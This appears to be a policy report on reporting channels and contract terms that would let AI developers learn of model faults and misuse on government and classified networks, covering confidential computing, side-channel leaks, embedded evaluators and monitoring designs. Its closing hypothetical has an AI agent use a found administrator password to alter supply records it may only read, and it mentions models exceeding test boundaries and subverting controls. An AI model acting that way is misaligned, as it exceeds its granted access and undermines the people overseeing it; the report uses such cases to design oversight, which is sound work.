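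Google already studies its own AI products this way. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how users' devices encrypt their data and attach a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which also runs on protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs. Within the protected hardware, a small language model sorts each item into a category, and another program counts the items in each category and adds differentially private noise. Google's analysts see only the final figures, and outsiders can inspect the code. The company has used the system to find out what topics people record with its Recorder app.

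In a commercial cloud or a government region, an agency could use the same design to run the developer's classifier on prompts without revealing them to the developer or the host's staff. On an air-gapped network, the developer can't read the prompts anyway, so the hardware would be useful mainly for producing a signed record that could assure the developer that the agency had run the right classifier and had not altered the figures.

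The protection slows models only slightly if engineers set up the system well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one machine with the protection on and off. With it on, models processed 1–3% less text in a given time with a careful set-up, but 30–40% less with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in a low figure. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also found a small penalty, 4–8%, on NVIDIA's older H100 chips.

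Security is a bigger concern, because encryption hides the data a program reads but not everything about how the program behaves. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an insider at Google could learn about a user's data from the length of an encrypted message. In one example, after an attacker had filled the system with chosen inputs, the message was 190 bytes long if the last user had an Android phone and 217 bytes if the user had an iPhone. Memory use leaked information in a similar way.

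Google now adds a random amount of padding to the messages, and Bell-Clark and colleagues have proposed a fix for the memory leak. They list four other leaks as open research problems, including the timing of messages and the pattern in which a program reads its memory.

Someone with physical access to a machine may also be able to fake its attestations. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems by placing a device between the processor and its memory, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker with those keys could make an unprotected NVIDIA system pass as a protected one. In a government data centre, the agency and its host control the building, so a developer that relied on the hardware's attestations would still have to trust both of them.

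The hardware also doesn't control what the approved program outputs, so a program that can write free text can release a secret while working as designed. If an agency hides prompts from everyone without running a classifier inside the protected area, nobody can look for misuse. *FuseFSS* (2026), which hides prompts with cryptography rather than hardware, acknowledges that such privacy may complicate abuse monitoring. It suggests limiting who can use a system and how often, and checking outputs where an authorised user receives them.

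### Reproducing a fault on unclassified text

An individual report is most useful when it includes a prompt that makes the model fail again. The agency can often write one without using classified information.

Anthropic has done something similar with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a shareable list of signs that a conversation might be about building a nuclear weapon, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the company tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, so neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other.

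The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that only about a quarter of the prompts, or roughly 80, were harmless. A classifier could easily flag none of 80 harmless prompts and still wrongly flag 2% or 3% of harmless conversations in general. When Anthropic ran it on real traffic, it flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second system recognised as harmless when it reviewed flagged conversations together. People in a classified setting can therefore use invented text to warn a developer about a problem, but that text may be less messy than real conversations.

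The process could be quicker for a fault in daily work. Suppose a model that summarises intercepted messages reports a cancelled meeting as going ahead. An engineer with clearance would delete parts of the prompt, one at a time, to find the shortest text that still causes the mistake. The engineer might discover that the model confuses the latest message with an older one quoted below it, and could describe that fault to the developer in one sentence without mentioning the meeting.

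The engineer would then write an example from scratch, perhaps some emails about a cancelled football match, and run it many times on the same version of the model. If the model fails on the original prompt 30 times in 100 but on the football emails only twice in 100, the engineer has probably not found the cause. If the rates are similar, the developer can use the emails to study the fault on its own copy of the model and later to test a fix.

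Writing a new example from scratch is safer than replacing names in the original, because dates, message lengths and the order of events can also identify the source. Under the 2009 executive order, a paraphrase of classified information is still classified.

Before the agency sends the example to the developer, an official who knows what is secret about the original work would have to confirm that the example contains none of it. The official would normally rely on the agency's classification guide, and might need to consult any other agency whose documents were in the prompt. They should also see the agency's earlier reports to the developer, because the new example could reveal something secret when combined with them. No procedure for reviewing reports of AI model faults appears to be public, so it is unclear which office would do this. An office that normally reviews speeches and articles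 might take weeks.

Some faults cannot be reproduced without revealing something about the mission. A model might misread signals from only one secret sensor, so any example that reproduces the fault would also describe the sensor. Another fault might appear only when an agent uses several classified databases together, and disappear when an engineer replaces them with simple invented ones. Sometimes the type of task is itself secret, so even an example with invented names would reveal that the agency uses AI for it.

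A description of the fault could also help an enemy exploit it before the agency installs a fix, which may take months on a classified network. The agency might reasonably delay reporting the fault if it can switch off the affected feature, but the developer cannot start on a fix until it knows about the fault.

In these cases, the agency could show the original text to the developer's cleared engineers inside the classified system. The engineers might find the cause and work out a safer setting. They could not train a new model on the text using the company's ordinary computers, so a full repair would require either a classified training facility or an unclassified example, which nobody has yet written.

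## Which contract terms would create a working reporting path?

An agency can often describe a fault without revealing its work, but almost nothing requires the agency to send that description or the companies in between to pass it on. A contract can create these duties, but it has to specify who monitors the model, who may read the text, how quickly they must report a problem, and what happens if they don't.

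A contract could plausibly divide the work in six ways. The developer could store and review the data itself, or put its own security-cleared staff inside the system. Either the host or the agency could do the monitoring, with a duty to notify the developer. An independent reviewer with a clearance could act as an intermediary between the agency and the companies. Or the developer could receive only statistics and sanitised fault reports, which leave out government information.

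### The feedback channel that agencies already request

The closest thing to a reporting path in federal purchasing rules is in a memorandum about political bias. The White House budget office (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* on 11 December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Under its two principles, the language models that agencies buy should be truthful about facts and ideologically neutral.

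Agencies must ask each vendor for a way to send feedback about outputs that violate these principles. A general inbox or a named product contact is enough. By 11 March 2026, agencies also had to create a process for their staff to report such outputs.

The reporting channel in OMB's memorandum is too narrow for safety problems. It would probably cover a made-up court citation, because that is a factual error, but it would not cover an agent that deletes files against its instructions or a model that helps an employee stalk someone. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

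The feedback also goes to the vendor, which may be a reseller or an integrator. OMB acknowledges that what such a vendor can find out or change depends on the developer's cooperation. It sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the vendor to forward anything to the developer. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies have to change only "to the extent practicable".

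OMB's remedy is more useful. It lets an agency terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct an identified breach, which penalizes the refusal rather than the bad output. A similar rule would give developers less reason to fear safety notices.

OMB could improve the channel with little effort by letting staff use it to report dangerous behaviour and requiring vendors to forward those reports. It would need to act before 11 December 2027, when the memorandum expires unless OMB extends it.

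### Letting the developer look

A developer that reviews the data itself gets the best information and can start on a fix the same day. The precedent is Amazon Bedrock's June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5, which required customers to accept `provider_data_share`. A fairer contract would also require something of the developer, for example that it tell the agency within 72 hours of finding misuse in the agency's account.

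The main objection to sharing is the risk of leaks. According to InfoQ, AWS later advised customers to use Fable in a separate project with sharing turned on and to keep their production work under zero retention. A civilian agency could divide its work the same way. But on a classified network, the developer's ordinary offices could not lawfully receive the text.

Developer staff with security clearances avoid that problem by reading the text where it is. OpenAI describes such an arrangement with the Defense Department, but the published clauses contain no duty to report and no deadline. The remedy OpenAI mentions is ending the contract if the government breaks its terms.

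That remedy revives the department's fear that a vendor could veto its operations. A contract could address this by letting the developer's staff read alerts, ask questions and report problems inside the government, while barring the company from suspending the service because of what they saw. If a dispute continued, the company could withdraw with 180 days' notice, the same period the department gave itself to stop using Claude.

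Some developers would refuse, since they might have to spend six months supporting a use they found unacceptable. But a developer such as Anthropic, which cannot switch off a model deployed on the department's networks, would give up little practical power by agreeing.

### Making the host or the agency report

AWS and Microsoft already check for abuse and contact the customer when they find it. A developer could include a term in the licence that lets them host its model, requiring them to notify the developer too. Secrecy rules would still limit what they could send the developer.

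An organisation that runs somebody else's model can notice when the model exceeds the limits set for it. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of their tests. Some tests of this kind deliberately use weaker safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. It is also unclear whether a contract required the partners to tell OpenAI.

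A host can see the commands an agent issues, but it may not know which ones the agency has permitted. Deleting 500 records, for example, could be a routine clean-up or a dangerous fault. The contract should therefore require the host to report a reasonable suspicion and let the agency determine whether the action was allowed.

The agency knows the permissions and the people. It also already holds the text, so its monitoring creates no new risk of a leak to a company. But it would have to report its own failures, possibly to a supplier it has quarrelled with.

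Some of that reluctance would disappear if the notice described only the model's behaviour and left out who was at fault, and if the developer promised not to publish it. An agency could still withhold a notice, and the developer would have no way to tell. Suing a government customer over a notice it never sent would almost certainly fail. A better remedy would be for the agency's inspector general to compare a sample of the logs with the notices each year.

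Small integrators would object to the cost. In the earlier example of a department that sends a million prompts a day, reviewing the flags took ten or eleven people, and on a classified system they would all need clearances. The contract should therefore leave monitoring to the host or the agency, so that the integrator would only have to report faults it noticed itself and forward other parties' notices. It should also cap what the integrator could owe for a late notice.

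### What embedded evaluators show about an independent reviewer

An independent reviewer could report a problem that the agency would prefer to hide, without giving the developer a role in the operation. The closest precedents are two programmes from autumn 2026 that put outside evaluators inside AI companies.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined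 categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developer's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

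In both programmes, the evaluators study the developer's own models, tests and internal systems, and report to the public as well as to the company. Neither programme was built for classified use. A reviewer on a government network would study the agency's use of a model and report to the developer, so the agency would have secrets to protect, as Anthropic and OpenAI do now. Several of the programmes' terms could still apply.

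| Subject | What the evaluators and developers agreed | Equivalent on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for access | Transluce can ask for more access, OpenAI decides, and Transluce reports the requests and answers publicly | The reviewer records every refusal for the inspector general |
| Equipment | METR and Transluce work on site with devices the company provides | The reviewer's notes stay on the agency's computers |
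| Redaction | OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | The agency can remove classified details, but not a fault that embarrasses it |
| Explaining gaps | Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | The reviewer can tell the developer that a report is incomplete |
| Tips from employees | Apollo Research cannot publish them unless OpenAI confirms them or it establishes the facts independently | The reviewer can investigate a tip before the agency confirms it |
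| Disputes | Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings | The inspector general or a congressional committee receives the full report |

The redaction terms come from Apollo Research's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. An agency could use a similar delay to keep the details of an attack from spreading before it installed a fix. The delay would need a time limit, because a fix can take months to reach a classified network.

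METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say whether they depended on the missing evidence. An agency would probably withhold even more, but a developer could still act on a bare conclusion. If the agency reported only that a certain model version ignores limits on its permissions, the developer could look for the same behaviour in its commercial customers' use of the model.

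### Could the reviewer be independent?

Critics doubt that an organisation can hold a company to account when the company controls the organisation's access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Safety researchers made a similar complaint about the OpenAI programme, telling NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that it fell far short of the "employee level" access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

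A reviewer on a classified network would depend even more on the agency, because the agency could end the reviewer's access by citing security. The contract could give the reviewer a fixed term and allow early removal only if the agency gives a written reason that the inspector general can examine.

A government reviewer would also ideally get its funding from a body that neither the agency nor the developer controls. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

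The government could supply the reviewer, most obviously from the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That arrangement would make it hard for them to report a failure that embarrassed the administration.

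A reviewer also gives spies another target. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. If a reviewer working on a classified network kept all its records there, a break-in at its own office would expose much less.

The work would have to be continuous, unlike a six-week pilot. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments of developers, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Quarterly reports could reveal a pattern across many incidents, but a dangerous fault needs to be reported within days.

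The reviewer should be able to examine the integrator's software as well as the model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, pointed out at a conference covered by EconoTimes that testing only the model can miss the effect of the software around it. If an agent took an unauthorized action because the integrator had set its permissions wrongly, retraining the model would not fix the problem.

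Finally, the contract should require a written response to each of the reviewer's findings, from the agency or the developer, depending on who can correct the problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence decisions.

### Sending only statistics and fault reports

An agency would most easily accept a contract under which no outsider reads any text. The agency would send the developer weekly counts, with random noise added for privacy if necessary, and a description of each fault it confirmed. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works partly like this, since OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

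Developers might like the arrangement for a worse reason, which is that a weekly count of flags probably could not start a state's reporting deadline, whereas a credible notice of a serious incident could.

A contract can state that receiving a notice is not an admission of fault, and it can limit its own penalties to developers that fail to answer. These terms would remove some of the legal risk of receiving notices, but a developer whose model had injured someone could still face a lawsuit, because a contract cannot cancel a duty under state law.

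In the comparison below, the duties, deadlines and remedies are proposals, and the last column gives the closest real arrangement.

| Design | Duty | Who reads content | Deadline | Remedy for breach | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer review | The developer checks stored text and reports misuse to the agency | Developer | 72 hours | The agency can end the data sharing | Fable 5 on Bedrock, June 2026 |
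| Cleared developer staff | The developer's staff check alerts inside the system | Cleared staff and agency | 24 hours to the agency, 72 to the company | The agency can replace the staff; the developer can leave with 180 days' notice | OpenAI's Defense Department agreement |
| Host notice | The host monitors and tells the agency and developer | Host and agency | 24 hours to the agency, 72 to the developer | The developer can audit the host and charge an agreed sum | AWS and Microsoft's abuse checks, which notify only the customer |
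| Agency notice | The agency monitors and starts a notice to the developer | Agency | 72 hours | The inspector general investigates missed notices | OMB's process for staff reports |
| Independent reviewer | The reviewer checks alerts and tells the agency and developer | Reviewer and agency | 24 hours to the agency, 72 to the developer | Obstruction goes to the inspector general or Congress | METR at Anthropic and the four assessors at OpenAI |
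| Statistics and fault reports | The agency sends counts and describes confirmed faults | Agency | Weekly for counts, 10 days for descriptions | The inspector general investigates missing reports | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |

### A minimum set of terms

Some terms are necessary whichever party does the monitoring. In plain words, they could read:

1. The agency, integrator, host and developer each name a contact and a deputy who can receive a notice at any hour. If a contact changes, that party tells the others within a week.
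2. The clock starts when anyone working for any party has good reason to believe that the model exceeded its permissions, helped to cause serious harm or ran without a required safeguard. It does not matter whether the developer knows.
3. The party that finds the problem tells the agency within 24 hours and sends a short standard notice to the next company in the chain within 72 hours. Each company forwards the notice within 24 hours, until both the agency and the developer have it.
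4. The agency approves the wording of the standard notice before the system goes live. A named official then has 10 days after the agency learns of a problem to decide what else can leave, and must give a written reason for holding anything back. Embarrassment is not a valid reason. If the official misses the deadline, the decision passes to a more senior official.
5. No party punishes a person or a company for using this channel in good faith.
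6. The developer answers each notice within 10 days with a temporary measure, a date for a fix or a reason for doing neither. The agency records within 30 days of receiving a fix whether it will install it, who decided and why.

The standard notice would give the model version, the type of problem and its severity, but not the unit, place or task involved. Approving the wording in advance matters most on an air-gapped network, where the agency controls everything that leaves. Without that approval, a host or reviewer with an urgent warning would have to wait for the agency to clear it, and the agency might want to suppress it. The agency would still need a way to stop a notice whose timing alone could expose an operation, and the reviewer or inspector general should be told each time it stops one.

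If nobody has decided whether to release a description by the deadline, the decision should pass to someone more senior. This is slower than releasing the description automatically, but safer, because an unchecked description might contain secrets.

The fifth term's protection has to cover companies because the Defense Department held an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor against Anthropic. Under this term, a developer could ask through the official channel whether its model had caused a problem, and the department could not cite the question as a reason to exclude the developer. The term would not give the developer a right to suspend the service or approve operations.

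The terms would also have to name the developer. An agency's contract binds only the company that signs it, and GSA's September purchasing clause applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. The integrator's contract with the host and the host's licence from the developer would need matching terms, or the notice would stop at the first company with no duty to forward it.

The Defense Department planned in March to set up a working group with AI developers and cloud providers, according to OpenAI. Such a group could agree on one standard notice, so that small integrators would not have to negotiate a different form with every supplier.

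### One agent under six contracts

Suppose an AI agent on a Secret network helps a military supply office. It is allowed to read stock records and draft orders, but not to change the records. The agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to alter records about three times a week. It makes the first change on day 0 and the third on day 5. The changes look plausible, so nobody complains, and the agency's next audit is on day 30.

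The table shows how the minimum terms would work in each design if everyone used all the time allowed. Whoever has a duty to monitor spots the pattern on day 5. The integrator and the host stand between the agency and the developer, but cleared developer staff and the independent reviewer can contact the developer directly.

| Design | Who learns first, and what | Agency knows | Developer gets the standard notice | Developer gets a usable description |
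|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer review | The agency finds altered records on day 30, because no text can reach the developer | Day 30 | Day 35 | Day 42 |
| Cleared developer staff | The staff see the commands and the prompts on day 5 | Day 6 | Day 8 | Day 16 |
| Host notice | The host sees suspicious commands on day 5 but cannot tell whether the agency allowed them | Day 6 | Day 8 | Day 18 |
| Agency notice | The agency sees the commands, prompts and permissions on day 5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 17 |
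| Independent reviewer | The reviewer sees the commands, prompts and permissions on day 5 | Day 6 | Day 8 | Day 16 |
| Statistics and fault reports | The developer gets weekly counts that probably look normal; the agency finds altered records on day 30 | Day 30 | Day 35 | Day 42 |

The agency's most urgent step is to change the password, which it can do as soon as it knows. In the four designs with daily monitoring inside the system, the agent alters records three or four times before the agency can stop it, compared with about 13 times in the other two designs.

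The weekly count helps little because three events are too few to stand out from the noise. With the noise level from the earlier example (ε = 0.5) and an alarm threshold of 6.5, the developer would notice such a week only about 9% of the time. Over four such weeks, its chance of noticing at least one would still be only about 30%.

The four monitored designs differ little as long as everybody cooperates. If the agency kept the matter quiet, the developer would hear nothing under agency notice. Under the other designs, the developer's staff, the host or the reviewer could still send the standard notice by day 8, unless the agency blocked it. The host would risk losing a customer by sending the notice, and the developer's staff would risk another accusation of interfering in operations. The reviewer would risk the least, provided the agency could not easily remove it.

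The minimum terms make the most difference in the two slowest designs. Under developer review, the developer might never learn of the fault if the contract doesn't require the audit's findings to be forwarded.

### Which design suits which system?

Host notice is the best starting point for ordinary civilian work on a commercial cloud. The host already has the monitoring tools, and a small agency may have nobody to read alerts. Agency staff should still be able to report faults that the host cannot recognise, such as a wrong benefits decision. Developer review makes sense for the most capable models if the agency keeps personal and controlled information out of them.

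Sensitive unclassified work, such as health records or criminal investigations, calls for agency notice. The agency can keep the records inside its own system and send out sanitised fault reports, along with weekly alert counts to help show whether a new model version is causing more alerts. Agencies that cannot staff this could pay for a shared monitoring team elsewhere in the government, if the law allows that team to see the data. The inspector general's yearly check would matter more here than in ordinary civilian work because no outsider would be monitoring the system.

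On classified networks, the agency should do the daily monitoring, and an independent cleared reviewer should have access to the same alerts. Cleared developer staff could help reproduce a fault when the agency or reviewer asks, without watching operations all the time. This is the most expensive combination, and nobody has tried it. AI agents that can change records or control other systems would be a sensible place to start, because their mistakes can do damage before a person reads the output.
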